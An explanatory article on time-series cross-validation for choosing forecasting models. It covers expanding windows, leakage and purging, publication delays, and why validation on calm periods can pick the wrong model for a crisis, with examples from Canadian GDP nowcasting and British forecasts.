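# Time-series cross-validation when conditions change: expanding windows, validation periods without a crisis, and randomly drawn validation points

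## Choosing a model with data that come in time order

Time-series cross-validation is a family of methods for comparing forecasting models on past data. The forecaster picks an earlier date, fits each candidate model to the data available by then, predicts what came next, and checks the predictions against what happened. The forecaster repeats this for many dates, gives each model an overall score, and uses the model that scores best. Economists choose models of economic growth this way, and businesses choose models of retail sales or electricity demand. The scores are a good guide only if the scored dates resemble the period ahead. If those dates come from calm years and a crisis follows, the forecaster may well have picked the wrong model.

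Canada's official figures for monthly gross domestic product (GDP) come out with a delay of six to eight weeks, so economists estimate them before the release, a practice called nowcasting. In *Macroeconomic Predictions Using Payments Data and Machine Learning*, Chapman and Desai (2022) of the Bank of Canada nowcast each month's GDP growth from the same month a year earlier. Their predictors include 18 monthly series on payments, such as the value and number of debit-card purchases, along with consumer prices, unemployment, an index of financial stress, a survey of consumer confidence and the latest published GDP figure. The training data cover the 166 months from March 2005 to December 2018, including the financial crisis of 2008. The test data cover the 24 months from January 2019 to December 2020, the last ten of which fall in the COVID-19 pandemic.

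### Configurations and the data that judge them

Gradient boosting did best for Chapman and Desai. It adds up many small decision trees, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. Its hyperparameters, the settings chosen before fitting starts, include the number of trees, the number of levels of yes-or-no splits allowed in each tree, and the weight given to each tree. For one of their GDP nowcasts, Chapman and Desai settled on 1,000 trees, one level of splits and a weight of 0.1.

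A configuration is one candidate model with all its hyperparameters fixed before fitting. Changing the number of trees to 500 gives a different configuration, and so does switching to linear regression. Three hyperparameters with four possible values each give 64 configurations to choose from.

Fit to the training data is a poor basis for choosing a configuration, because a flexible enough model can fit anything. A single tree with enough splits can give each of the 166 training months its own branch and reproduce every growth figure exactly. Its training error is then zero, but it may still be useless for forecasting January 2019. A forecaster who relies on training error will therefore tend to choose the most flexible configuration on the list. *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* (Schnaubelt, 2019) traces this warning to a 1931 paper.

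Forecasters therefore divide the data into training, validation and test sets. They fit every configuration to the training data, compare the fitted models on validation data that were not used for fitting, and keep the configuration with the lowest error. They use the test data only to evaluate that final choice. Its validation error is not a fair measure of its accuracy, because some of its lead over the other 63 configurations is probably due to luck on the validation points. In the Canadian case, the validation months must come from the 166 months before 2019, because the later 24 are for testing.

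The usual yardstick in this work is the root-mean-square error, or RMSE. For n predictions, with yₜ the true value at time t and ŷₜ the prediction,

RMSE = √[ (1/n) × Σ (yₜ − ŷₜ)² ]

Suppose monthly growth was 2.0, 1.5 and −3.0 percent over three months, and a model predicted 1.0, 2.5 and 2.0. The errors are 1, −1 and −5, and their squares are 1, 1 and 25. The average square is 9, so the root mean squared error (RMSE) is 3 percentage points. The average size of the errors, ignoring sign, is only about 2.3. The RMSE is higher because squaring gives large errors extra weight, and the one bad month accounts for 25 of the 27 points in the sum of squares. Over a period that contains a crash, a model's RMSE therefore depends heavily on how well it predicted growth during the crash.

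### Ordinary k-fold cross-validation

A single validation set uses up scarce data and may be unrepresentative. The standard remedy in machine learning is k-fold cross-validation. With k = 5 and the 166 Canadian months, this method would shuffle the months and split them into five parts of 33 or 34. It would fit a configuration to four of the parts and measure its error on the fifth, repeat this until each part had been left out once, and average the five errors. Each set of validation points, together with the training data used to predict them, is a fold. Every month is used once for validation and four times for training.

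The theory behind the method assumes that observations are independent and identically distributed: each is a fresh draw from the same distribution, and none has any influence on the others. A little algebra from Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, shows where independence comes in. Write an observation as y = μ + ε, where μ is the part that a perfect model could predict and ε is noise. Let m be the prediction from a model that did not train on this observation. The squared error is then

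(y − m)² = ε² + (μ − m)² + 2(μ − m)ε

The noise term ε² is the same for every configuration, so it cannot affect the ranking. The term (μ − m)² measures how far the prediction m is from the predictable part μ, which is what the forecaster wants to compare. With independent data, the cross term 2(μ − m)ε averages to zero, because m is computed only from other observations, which contain no information about ε. K-fold therefore ranks the configurations correctly on average.

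In a time series, other observations do contain some of the noise ε. If a surprise in October affects November's figure, a model trained on November has been fitted partly to October's noise, so its prediction for October is correlated with that noise. The cross term then no longer averages out to zero. Worse, its size can differ between configurations, so it can change which one ranks first.

### What shuffling does to ordered data

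Suppose the shuffle puts October 2008 among the validation months and leaves September and November 2008 in the training data. The model then only has to fill a gap between two crisis months, which is much easier than forecasting, because a forecaster in October 2008 would not have had November's data. The forecast origin is the last moment whose data a model may use when it makes a prediction. Leakage is the use, in training or in selection, of information that would not have been available at the forecast origin. Chapman and Desai reject shuffled k-fold partly because future data would give the model "an unfair advantage" in predicting the past. Shuffling also leaves holes in the training series. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that methods that step through a series from start to end, such as exponential smoothing, may be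 unable to handle these holes.

The problem is worse when each input is a window of consecutive values. Daniel (2019), in *Financial Time Series Data Processing for Machine Learning*, considers a model that reads 20 days of stock returns and predicts the next day's. One window covers days 0 to 19, and the next covers days 1 to 20. If the windows are shuffled before they are split, a validation window may share 19 of its 20 returns with a training window. If the windows on both sides of it are in the training data, together they contain all 20. A model that has only memorized its training windows will then appear to generalize. Daniel's remedy is to split the windows into training, validation and test sets in time order and shuffle only within the training set.

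*The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (Li, 2026) measures this false skill in a simulation where the true skill is known to be zero. The data are 3,000 independent random numbers that stand in for returns, so past values can't help predict future ones. The target at each point is the sum of the next 20 returns, and the predictors are four moving averages of past returns. The model finds the training point with the most similar moving averages and uses its target as the prediction. Shuffled 5-fold cross-validation still reported a correlation of 0.318 between predictions and outcomes, which would be high for a real forecast of returns.

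Overlapping sums explain this result. Moving averages change slowly, so the most similar training point is often adjacent in time, and its 20-period sum shares 19 terms with the sum the model must predict. The training data therefore contain most of the answer. When Li cut the same series into five unbroken blocks instead of shuffling it, the reported correlation fell to 0.004, with a standard error of 0.012. Both versions train on about the same amount of future data, but with unbroken blocks only the points near a block's edges have close neighbors in the training set.

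Li also varied the distance directly, by deleting all training points within a given number of periods on either side of the validation point:

| Periods deleted on each side | Reported correlation (truth: 0) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.340 |
| 2 | 0.134 |
| 4 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.012 |
| 16 or more | about 0 |

In a series whose behavior never changes, nearly all the harm from using future data comes from data close to the validation point. A leak inflates every configuration's score, and it also distorts the choice between them because, as Li notes, picking the top score favors whichever configuration benefits most from the leak.

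The Canadian data also overlap, since growth from March to March and growth from April to April share eleven of their twelve monthly changes. If shuffling put one of those months in the training data and the other in the validation data, the training data would already contain most of the growth figure the model has to predict.

### When ordinary k-fold is valid anyway

A well-known exception is that standard k-fold can be used for purely autoregressive models whose errors are uncorrelated, as Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) show in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*. A purely autoregressive model predicts a series from a fixed number of its own past values and has no other predictors. Its data form a table in which each row holds, say, three consecutive values and the value that followed them. K-fold shuffles these rows. If the three past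 values contain all the past information that helps predict the next one, the error in one row is unrelated to the error in another, so the order of the rows does not matter.

The result holds only if the series is stationary, meaning that its distribution stays the same over time, and the model includes all the past values that matter. Including too many is fine, but a model that uses one past value when three are relevant leaves a pattern in its errors, and k-fold will then make it look more accurate than it is. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) gives the same warning about misspecified regressions. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend checking the errors with the Ljung-Box test, a standard test for correlation between errors at different times. Where the conditions hold, they consider k-fold useful for short series, since time-ordered schemes have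 very little training data for their earliest predictions.

Lusompa disputes even this exception. In the simplest case, the data follow the autoregressive model yₜ = ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ and the candidate model has exactly this form, so only ρ is unknown. To predict October, k-fold estimates ρ from the other rows. The rows after October contain October's noise, because each value feeds into the next. The estimate of ρ then depends on that noise, so the cross term from the algebra above does not generally average out to zero. The last observation in the series is the only one without this problem, because no rows come after it.

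Lusompa grants that the bias fades as the series grows, because the estimate of ρ converges to the same number whichever row is left out. The note shows that uncorrelated errors are not enough to make k-fold unbiased, but it does not estimate the bias in a series of realistic length or show that k-fold often picks the wrong configuration. In simulations by Bergmeir and colleagues, k-fold compared well with time-ordered validation.

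This dispute matters little for the Canadian nowcasts. The models are not purely autoregressive, because their predictors include payments, prices and unemployment. It is also doubtful that a sample containing a financial crisis is stationary, even though Chapman and Desai use growth rates to bring it closer to stationarity. They need a scheme that keeps training data before validation data, and the usual one is the expanding window, in which the training data grow as the forecast origin moves forward.

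### Persistent and recurring shift

Keeping the data in time order prevents leakage from the future, but it does not address distribution shift, which is a change over time in the data or in the relation between the predictors and the target. A shift is persistent if the new conditions last, and recurring if earlier conditions return.

The payments data contain a clear persistent shift. Until 2012, the Canadian government's direct deposits went through the same payment stream as payrolls and other automated transfers. In April 2012 they moved permanently to a separate stream. The value and number of payments in the old stream dropped suddenly, although the move had not affected anyone's income. A model trained on earlier months to associate falling payments with falling GDP would have wrongly predicted a fall in GDP. Chapman and Desai corrected for this by adding the two streams back together,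 which they could do because they knew the cause.

Economic crises are shifts in conditions that recur. Canadian growth fell sharply in the 2008 crisis, recovered, and fell sharply again in 2020. Conditions in 2020 resembled those in 2008, but not in every respect. In 2008, the combined stream of transfers and government deposits shrank along with the economy. From April 2020, it grew while the economy shrank, because the government was sending support payments to people affected by the pandemic.

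After a persistent shift, recent months are the best validation data, and older ones may be misleading. With a recurring shift, the most informative months may be old ones. In the Canadian training data, for example, the closest match to the spring of 2020 was more than ten years earlier. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that even time-ordered validation will grossly underestimate future error if a sudden break lies ahead and the available data contain nothing like it.

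## How expanding-window cross-validation works

Expanding-window cross-validation reconstructs the forecasts a model would have made in the past, adding one observation to the training data each time the forecast origin moves forward.

### The procedure

Number the periods in time order, and let T be the last one available for validation. For one configuration, the steps are:

1. Choose a first origin R, so that periods 1 to R form the smallest training set.
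2. Fit the configuration to periods 1 to R.
3. Predict period R + 1 and record the error.
4. Move the origin to R + 1, refit the configuration to periods 1 to R + 1, and predict period R + 2.
5. Continue in the same way up to period T, then average the errors into one score.

The forecaster puts every configuration through the same periods and keeps the one with the lowest score.

In symbols, the training set for validation period t is {1, 2, …, t − 1}. Let ŷₜ(c) be the prediction for period t from configuration c fitted to that set. Group the validation periods into K folds, and let Vₖ be the set of nₖ validation periods in fold k. The score S(c) is then

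RMSEₖ(c) = √[ (1/nₖ) × Σ (yₜ − ŷₜ(c))² ], summing over the periods t in Vₖ

S(c) = (1/K) × [ RMSE₁(c) + RMSE₂(c) + … + RMSE_K(c) ]

Chapman and Desai compute one RMSE per fold and score each configuration by the plain average over the folds. A forecaster could also compute a single RMSE over all the validation periods, and the two methods can rank configurations differently. Suppose there are five folds of equal length, one with a crisis and four without. Configuration A has an RMSE of 5 in the crisis fold and 1 in each calm fold. Configuration B has an RMSE of 4 in the crisis fold and 1.3 in each calm fold. The average of the five RMSEs is 1.80 for A and 1.84 for B, so A ranks higher. The single RMSE over all periods is 2.41 for A and 2.13 for B, so B ranks higher. Taking the square root within each fold before averaging reduces the influence of the crisis fold. With only one period per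 fold, each RMSE is that period's absolute error, so the score is the mean absolute error, which gives large errors no extra weight.

Once the forecaster has chosen a configuration, the same procedure continues through the test data. In the Canadian case, the model for January 2019 trains on 166 months and the model for December 2020 trains on 189. Each refit changes the model but keeps the same hyperparameters. By the autumn of 2020, the training data include the first months of the pandemic, but the number and depth of the trees were chosen using data only up to 2018.

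### Five blocks of Canadian data

The test period is 24 months long, so it is natural to validate on blocks of 24 months too. Five consecutive blocks fit into the Canadian training data if the first one starts in October 2008:

| Block | Validation months | Training months for the first prediction | Training months for the last prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 2008 – September 2010 | 43 | 66 |
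| 2 | October 2010 – September 2012 | 67 | 90 |
| 3 | October 2012 – September 2014 | 91 | 114 |
| 4 | October 2014 – September 2016 | 115 | 138 |
| 5 | October 2016 – September 2018 | 139 | 162 |

To predict October 2008, the forecaster fits the configuration to the 43 months from March 2005 to September 2008, then adds October and refits to predict November. The last prediction, for September 2018, uses 162 months. Validation does not use the final three months of 2018, which first serve as training data when testing begins.

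Each configuration needs 120 fits, one for every validation month, so 64 configurations need 7,680. That is feasible with 166 rows of data and small trees, but it may not be with a large neural network. Schnaubelt reduces the number of fits by refitting once per block instead of once per period, which in this layout means five fits per configuration. The drawback is that the model that predicts September 2010 would then have training data that end in September 2008.

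### Variants of the scheme

Several related schemes differ only in which periods they use for training and which for validation. The formulas below follow Schnaubelt's versions, with one fit per fold. Let b be the block length and let oᵢ = R + (i − 1)b be the forecast origin of fold i.

| Scheme | Training periods | Validation periods |
|---|---|---|
| Last block | 1 to T − b | T − b + 1 to T |
| Expanding (growing) window | 1 to oᵢ | oᵢ + 1 to oᵢ + b |
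| Rolling window | oᵢ − R + 1 to oᵢ | oᵢ + 1 to oᵢ + b |
| Rolling origin, all later data | 1 to oᵢ | oᵢ + 1 to T |

Last-block validation is the simplest method. In the Canadian layout, it trains on 139 months and validates on the 24 months starting in October 2016. The model trains on nearly as much data as the final model will have, and each configuration needs only one fit. But the validation result depends on a single period. According to a guide hosted by the R Project, with a single forecast origin, an outlier or a sudden change of level can make a poor model beat a better one.

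The rolling window keeps the training set at R periods by dropping the oldest data as the origin moves forward. Schnaubelt quotes the economists Swanson and White, who favored it in 1997 because it discards "older and less relevant observations". Discarding old data makes sense after a persistent shift but is a bad idea if the shift is recurring. For example, with a 43-month window, the training data for the fifth Canadian block run from March 2013 to September 2016 and contain no crisis.

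The scheme in the last row uses the same training sets as the expanding window but scores each fit on all the months that follow. The first Canadian fit would predict all 120 remaining months, and the fifth would predict only the last 24. Recent months therefore appear in several validation sets, which Schnaubelt counts as an advantage if they best represent the future. If the forecaster averages the squared errors within each fold and then across folds, the fifth block gets about 46 percent of the weight and the first block, the only one with a crisis, gets 4 percent. With the expanding window, each block gets 20 percent. A forecaster who worries about another 2008 would probably want to give the crisis block more than 4 percent. The scheme also scores some predictions of the most recent months that come from models trained only on the oldest ones.

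Schnaubelt's simulations, which a later section describes, compare how accurately such schemes estimate future error.

### Where the schemes came from

Schnaubelt traces one of the first descriptions of a moving origin to Armstrong and Grohman's *A Comparative Study of Methods for Long-Range Market Forecasting* (1972), which compared three models on forecasts of U.S. air travel in the 1960s. Schnaubelt credits Makridakis's *Sliding Simulation* (1990) with the later idea of using an expanding window to choose models. Makridakis proposed running several methods in parallel and selecting by accuracy on data the methods had not been fitted to. He also chose a method separately for each forecasting horizon, since the best method for next month may not be the best for next year.

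Economists were using the same windows to evaluate forecasts at about that time, under other names. West and McCracken (1995), in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability*, distinguish recursive, rolling and fixed schemes. The recursive scheme is the expanding window. In the fixed scheme, the forecaster estimates the model once, on periods 1 to R, and uses those estimates for every later prediction. West and McCracken cite examples of all three from 1989 and 1990.

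Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, reviewed how forecasters ran such tests because they had paid the subject little formal attention, which made studies hard to replicate and compare. The review separates whether the origin stays fixed or moves from whether the training window grows or keeps its length. A "rolling origin" is therefore different from a "rolling window", since the origin also moves when the window expands. The review also distinguishes updating, where the forecaster feeds new observations to a model with its old coefficients, from recalibration, where the forecaster estimates the coefficients again. For a single series, Tashman recommended moving the origin, recalibrating, and using more than one test period, though few forecasting programs of the time did this adequately.

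### What common software does

Software offers all of these options, but the defaults vary. By default, *TimeSeriesSplit* in scikit-learn, a popular Python machine-learning library, uses an expanding window with five splits. It divides the number of observations by six, rounds down to get the length of each validation block, and adds any remainder to the first training set. For the 166 Canadian months, this gives training sets of 31, 58, 85, 112 and 139 months, each followed by a validation block of 27 months. The first validation block would run from October 2007 to December 2009.

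To refit monthly, the forecaster can pass the tool the first 163 months and ask for 120 splits of one month each. The training sets are then the same as in the five-block table. But the RMSE of a single month is that month's absolute error, so averaging the RMSE over the splits gives the mean absolute error. To get the score defined above, the forecaster has to group the errors into blocks before computing the RMSE.

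macroforecast, a Python package for economic forecasting, has separate schedules for refitting the model and for choosing its hyperparameters again. A forecaster could refit every month but choose a new configuration only once a year. Both happen at every origin by default. One of the package's shortcuts combines an expanding training window for the final forecasts with last-block validation on the latest 20 percent of the data. In the Canadian case that is about 33 months, none of them near a crisis. In Sequential Parameter Optimization's *model_selection.split_ts_cv*, another Python tool, the default is not to refit at all as the origin moves forward. Two forecasters who both report "time-series cross-validation" may therefore have done quite different things.

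### Small training sets and unequal folds

A drawback of the expanding window is that earlier folds have less training data than later ones. In the Canadian layout, the first prediction uses 43 months of training data, with 23 candidate predictors, including the 18 payment series. The last prediction uses 162 months.

A short training set usually raises the error of flexible configurations more than that of simple ones. The early folds therefore favor simple configurations, even if a more flexible one would do better with the 166 months available at the end of 2018. If every configuration's error rose by the same amount, the ranking would not change.

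A small first training set can make statistical tests on prediction errors unreliable. West and McCracken show that the standard tests generally ignore the uncertainty from estimating the model's parameters. This is safe when there are few predictions relative to the first training set, but in their simulations even one prediction for every four training observations was sometimes too many. The Canadian layout has 120 predictions and a first training set of 43 months, or nearly three predictions for each training observation.

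The only block with a crisis comes first, so the models tested on the crisis have the least training data, and almost none of it resembles a crisis. A random forest, one of the methods that Chapman and Desai tried, averages outcomes from its training data, so it cannot predict growth below the lowest figure in that data. In October 2008, that figure came from the previous three and a half years. By March 2020, the training data included the whole 2008 crisis. A configuration's error in the first block therefore measures how well it predicts growth during a first crisis with little training data, whereas in 2020 it had to predict growth during a second crisis with four times as much.

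In *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026) predict the fuel consumption of a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker from about 3.9 million measurements, taken one second apart between August 2024 and June 2025. They object to averaging errors across the folds of a standard expanding window, because the validation block stays the same size while the training set grows. The ratio between them therefore changes from fold to fold, so the average combines errors measured under different conditions and is hard to interpret.

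This version of expanding-window cross-validation keeps the ratio of training to validation data constant. It divides the record into ten equal parts and forms cumulative windows, each one part longer than the last. The first 80 percent of each window is for training and the final 20 percent is for validation. The method drops the first five windows because they contain too little history. The sixth window covers the first 60 percent of the record, so it uses the first 48 percent of the record for training and the next 12 percent for validation. The tenth window covers the whole record, using the first 80 percent for training and the last 20 percent for validation.

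This makes the folds more alike in only one respect. The last fold still has far more training data than the first, and the shortage of data in the early folds is what penalizes flexible models. The validation sets now also overlap, with the sixth covering 48 to 60 percent of the record and the seventh covering 56 to 70 percent. This change would be a poor choice for the Canadian data because validation would begin in late 2011 and miss the 2008 crisis.

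The icebreaker results show that the choice of scheme can greatly affect test error. Chittamuru and colleagues tuned XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, under three schemes and tested each result on the same later data. With speed over ground as the only speed measurement, the configuration chosen by their modified expanding window had an RMSE of 90 liters per hour, compared with 161 for the one chosen by k-fold with unbroken blocks, which trains partly on data from after the validation block. The scheme made no difference for ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large coefficients, because all three schemes selected the same penalty. Chittamuru and colleagues did not run the standard expanding window, so we cannot tell whether fixing the ratio improved the choice of configuration.

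### Too few separate blocks

After the first 43 Canadian months, 123 remain, enough for five separate blocks of 24 months. A forecaster who wants more blocks must shorten them, which makes the errors noisier, or start earlier, which makes the smallest training sets even smaller. Neither change adds a second crisis. However many configurations the forecaster compares, one of the five blocks contains the 2008 crisis and the other four come from ordinary years. Chapman and Desai mention the limited number of validation sets as one reason for drawing validation points at random instead.

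The five blocks are also not five independent trials, because every model trains on the 43 months before October 2008, and anything peculiar about those months affects all the scores. Chittamuru and colleagues tried a scheme without this overlap, cutting the record into three separate blocks, then training on the first 90 percent of each block and validating on the rest. The results varied far more from fold to fold than under their other two schemes. With 166 months, three separate blocks would each have about 50 months for training and five or six for validation, which is too little for most purposes.

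### Gaps between training and validation data

So far the training data have ended one period before the validation point, but sometimes they should end earlier. With a gap of g periods, the training set for period t becomes {1, 2, …, t − 1 − g}.

For ordinary cross-validation, Schnaubelt describes a method that Burman and colleagues introduced in 1994, which removes h observations from the training data on each side of each validation point. Racine extended it to blocks of validation points in 2000. The usual advice is to make h large enough that observations h periods apart are independent. An expanding window needs a gap only before the validation data, since it never trains on later data.

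Even on that side, requiring independence is too strict. Removing every overlap between the Canadian year-over-year growth figures would mean predicting October 2008 from data ending in October 2007. A forecaster in the autumn of 2008 already had most of the figures in between and could use them, so leaving them out makes the validation task harder than the real one.

The training set should contain only data the forecaster could have known at the forecast origin. In the earlier example, the model's target is the sum of the next 20 daily returns. On day 100, the target for day 80 is complete, because it covers days 81 to 100. The target for day 81 needs the return on day 101, which is not yet known. The forecaster must therefore drop days 81 to 99 from the training set, a gap of 19 days. Removing training rows because their targets extend into the validation period is called purging, and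 here it removes exactly the rows whose targets were still unknown.

### Publication delay

The publication delay for GDP creates the same problem, since October's figure comes out only in December. Chapman and Desai estimate each month's growth at three dates, and at each date they use the latest GDP figure then available as a predictor. The table shows what this means for October 2008, along with the gap that the same delay implies for the training set:

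| Date of the estimate | Latest published GDP month | Gap needed in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| October 1, 2008 | July | 2 months |
| November 1, 2008 | August | 1 month |
| December 1, 2008 | September | None |

When the November 1 estimate is made, September's payments are known but its GDP is not. A training row for September would include both, so the training set should stop at August and contain 42 months instead of 43. All three software tools described above have a setting for such a gap, and the default in each is zero. Leaving the default in place leaks one month of GDP that was not yet known into every fit for the November estimate, and two months into every fit for the October one.

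It is unclear whether Chapman and Desai avoid this. They account for release dates in their predictors and repeat the seasonal adjustment at each step with only the data available by then. But they train on "all the sample points before that date", where the date is the validation month. Read literally, this includes September when the model predicts October. They may have withheld the unpublished months without saying so.

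The leak would probably make little difference in ordinary times, since one extra month among a hundred changes a model only slightly, but it could matter more in a crisis. For example, the GDP figure for March 2020 was still unpublished on May 1. A model trained on that figure would already have one example of how the economy responded to the pandemic when it estimated April. The leak could affect the ranking of configurations as well as their errors, even though all of them follow the same training rule, because a flexible configuration may gain more from that one example than a simple one.

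Revisions are a related problem, because Canadian GDP figures can change years after their first release. In their main results, Chapman and Desai use the revised figures for every month, including in training, but a forecaster in 2008 would have had only the figures published by then. A gap of a month or two cannot correct for this. Training each model on the figures as they stood at its forecast origin would.

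## Why a calm validation period can pick the wrong model for a crisis

A forecaster who uses only data published by each forecast date can still choose the wrong model, because the validation months may all be calm while the months ahead are not. Chapman and Desai consider ordinary expanding-window validation useful in normal times. But when the test data contain a crisis and the validation data do not, they argue that the two sets have different distributions and that a model tuned mostly on normal months may perform badly in the crisis. They propose drawing validation months at random from a period that includes 2008.

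To illustrate the first problem, they plot the distribution of GDP growth in each set. The test set has a tail of very low growth from the pandemic months. Among the standard validation blocks, only the earliest has a similar tail, because it contains the 2008 crisis. The plot compares growth rates, not forecasting errors, so it does not show that the second problem occurs. A calm validation period leads to a bad choice only if the configuration with the lowest error in calm months does not also have the lowest error over the test period.

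### The break-even crisis share

Suppose every month is either calm or in crisis, and let the crisis share p be the fraction of months in crisis. If a configuration has expected squared error C in calm months and K in crisis months, its expected squared error over the whole period is

E(p) = (1 − p) × C + p × K

Now take two models. Model A is better in calm months and model B is better in a crisis. Choosing B costs (1 − p)(C_B − C_A) in the calm months and saves p(K_A − K_B) in the crisis months. Setting the cost equal to the saving and solving for p gives the share at which the preferred model changes:

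p* = (C_B − C_A) / [(C_B − C_A) + (K_A − K_B)]

Below p*, A has the lower expected error, and above it, B does.

For example, suppose A is wrong by 1 percentage point in every calm month and by 10 in every crisis month, while B is wrong by 1.6 in calm months and 7 in crisis months. The squared errors are 1 and 100 for A, and 2.56 and 49 for B. Then p* = 1.56 / (1.56 + 51), or about 3 percent. B's advantage in one crisis month offsets its disadvantage in almost 33 calm ones.

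| Crisis months out of 24 | RMSE of A | RMSE of B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | A |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.1 | B |
| 3 | 3.7 | 2.9 | B |
| 10 | 6.5 | 4.7 | B |

Model A easily beats model B on 24 calm validation months. If the test period then has ten crisis months, as the Canadian one does, A's RMSE is almost 40 percent higher than B's. A single crisis month among the 24 validation months would have led to choosing B instead.

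The break-even share is this low because squaring gives so much weight to crisis errors. If the forecaster compared average absolute errors instead, p* would be 0.6 / (0.6 + 3), or about 17 percent. Four crisis months in 24 would then produce a tie, and B would need five to win.

### Matching the crisis share is not necessary

The validation data do not need the same crisis share as the test data, as long as both shares are on the same side of p*. One crisis month in 24 (4 percent) and ten in 24 (42 percent) both lead to model B. Chapman and Desai try to make the validation and test distributions similar, which is more than the choice between these two models requires.

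It is still better to have more than one crisis month, because with only one, the choice depends on what happened in that month. If A had been wrong by 9 points instead of 10, it would have won the validation. For another pair of models, p* may also be much higher than 3 percent. A forecaster cannot calculate p* from calm months alone, because the formula uses the crisis errors.

The choice of model also depends on whether the forecaster uses a single RMSE or an average over folds. With a single RMSE over the five Canadian validation blocks, B is chosen once at least four of the 120 months are crisis months. With the average that Chapman and Desai use, B would need 17 crisis months in the first block. A forecaster who averages over folds could therefore include the 2008 crisis in the validation data and still choose the model that is best for calm years.

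### Which choices are at risk

Calm months are a poor test of any setting that matters mainly when growth, or the predictors of growth, are far from their averages.

**Regularization**, a penalty on large coefficients, pulls a model's predictions toward the average. Suppose GDP growth rises by 0.5 points for each extra point of growth in payments, and the penalty shrinks the coefficient from 0.5 to 0.4. When payments growth is one point from its average, the shrinkage causes an error of 0.1. When it is ten points below average, the error is 1.0, and the squared error is 100 times larger. In calm months the penalty may well be worth having because it also reduces the noise from other predictors, so validation on those months will tend to favor a strong penalty. But a weak penalty isn't always safer. If the usual relation doesn't hold in the crisis, a large coefficient multiplied by an unprecedented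 fall in payments gives a forecast of a collapse that doesn't happen.

**Tree depth.** A split that separates crisis months from the rest does not improve predictions for calm months, and it uses up one of the splits the tree is allowed. A forecaster who chooses the tree's depth using calm validation months therefore has no reason to allow an extra split for crises. A minimum group size can also keep the tree from separating crisis months. Suppose each final group must contain at least 20 training months, but there are only ten crisis months, with average growth of −5 percent. The tree has to group them with at least ten calm months. If it groups them with exactly ten, and growth in those ten averaged 2 percent, it predicts growth of −1.5 percent in a crisis.

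A forecaster who validates on calm months may stop training too early to predict a crisis well. Gradient boosting usually starts by predicting average growth. With a weight of 0.1 per tree, even trees that isolated the crisis months perfectly would leave 35 percent of the gap between average and crisis growth after ten trees and 12 percent after twenty. Predictions for calm months start close to their targets, so their error may stop falling long before that gap closes. If the forecaster stops adding trees then, the crisis forecasts will be too mild. The same can happen with a neural network if training stops when the error on calm months no longer improves.

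In calm years, a short rolling window may do best because the most recent months most resemble the next month. But choosing that window removes the last crisis from the training data.

A predictor that moves with the economy only during crises looks like noise in calm years. Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021), in *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, cite repeated findings that a large set of predictors may help only in periods of economic turmoil. A forecaster who validates on calm months could reasonably conclude that the extra predictors are not worth including.

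### Predictor scores in the Canadian data

The choice of predictors is a concern in the Canadian study because Chapman and Desai tune the number of payment series along with the other settings. They rank the series by a score based on their correlation with GDP growth, where a higher score means a closer linear relation. They recalculate the scores as the expanding window moves from October 2008 to December 2020.

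Most of the payment series scored high during the 2008 crisis. From 2011 to 2019 their scores were low and steady, with three exceptions: the value of paper payments such as checks, the total value of retail payments, and the number of payments through the main channel of banks' large-value system. A forecaster who tuned the model on those years would have had little reason to keep most of the other series.

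In 2020, some scores were the opposite of what they had been in 2008:

| Payment series | Score in the 2008 crisis | Score in the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Automated transfers, including government deposits | High | Low |
| Value of payments in the main large-value channel | High | Low |
| Withdrawals from shared cash machines | Low | High |

The value of large payments followed the same pattern as automated transfers, falling with the economy in 2008 but surging in 2020.

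This is a problem for the p* formula as well as for the choice of predictors. The formula uses a fixed number for a model's crisis error K, but a model that relied on automated transfers could have a low K in 2008 and a high one in 2020. Validation data that included 2008 would correctly have shown that payments data are useful in a crisis, but would also have favored two series that were much less useful in the next one.

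The scores are only rough evidence. They test one series at a time and can miss nonlinear relations. The scores for 2011 to 2019 also don't isolate the calm years, because the expanding training window still includes 2008.

### Reversals in British forecasts

Several studies report errors separately for calm and crisis periods, so readers can check whether the ranking of models changes. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues forecast 12 British economic series one to three months ahead, using 112 monthly British indicators and 19 American ones, with data starting in 1998. They compared 20 models on forecasts from January 2008 to late 2020, refitting and retuning them every month on an expanding window.

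The table gives some of their results for forecasts one month ahead. Each number is a model's mean squared error divided by that of a simple autoregression, so a number below 1 means the model beat the autoregression. The adaptive autoregression uses a random forest to adjust its coefficients to economic conditions. "With averages" means the predictors include moving averages of past data.

| Series and model | 2011–2019 | 2008–2019 | Pandemic months of 2020 |
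|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices: forecast of no change | 8.99 | 4.32 | 0.68 |
| Consumer prices: adaptive autoregression | 0.91 | 1.60 | 0.92 |
| Manufacturers' prices: elastic net | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Manufacturers' prices: random forest with averages | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| Housing costs: adaptive autoregression | 0.29 | 1.22 | 0.54 |
| Housing costs: LASSO with averages | 1.47 | 0.32 | 17.37 |

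For consumer prices, the no-change forecast was the worst model in 2011–2019 and the best in 2020. It assumes that prices will stay where they are, so it does badly in years of steady inflation and well when prices are barely rising. Extending the validation period back to 2008 would not have helped, because this forecast was also the worst over 2008–2019.

Manufacturers' prices are the closest match to the invented example of models A and B. The elastic net, a linear regression with a penalty on its coefficients, was slightly better before the pandemic, but the random forest was much better during it. The elastic net still led over the whole period from 2008 to 2020, with a ratio of 0.95 against the random forest's 1.10. The pandemic made up 11 of those 155 months, or 7 percent, which was evidently below p* for this pair of models.

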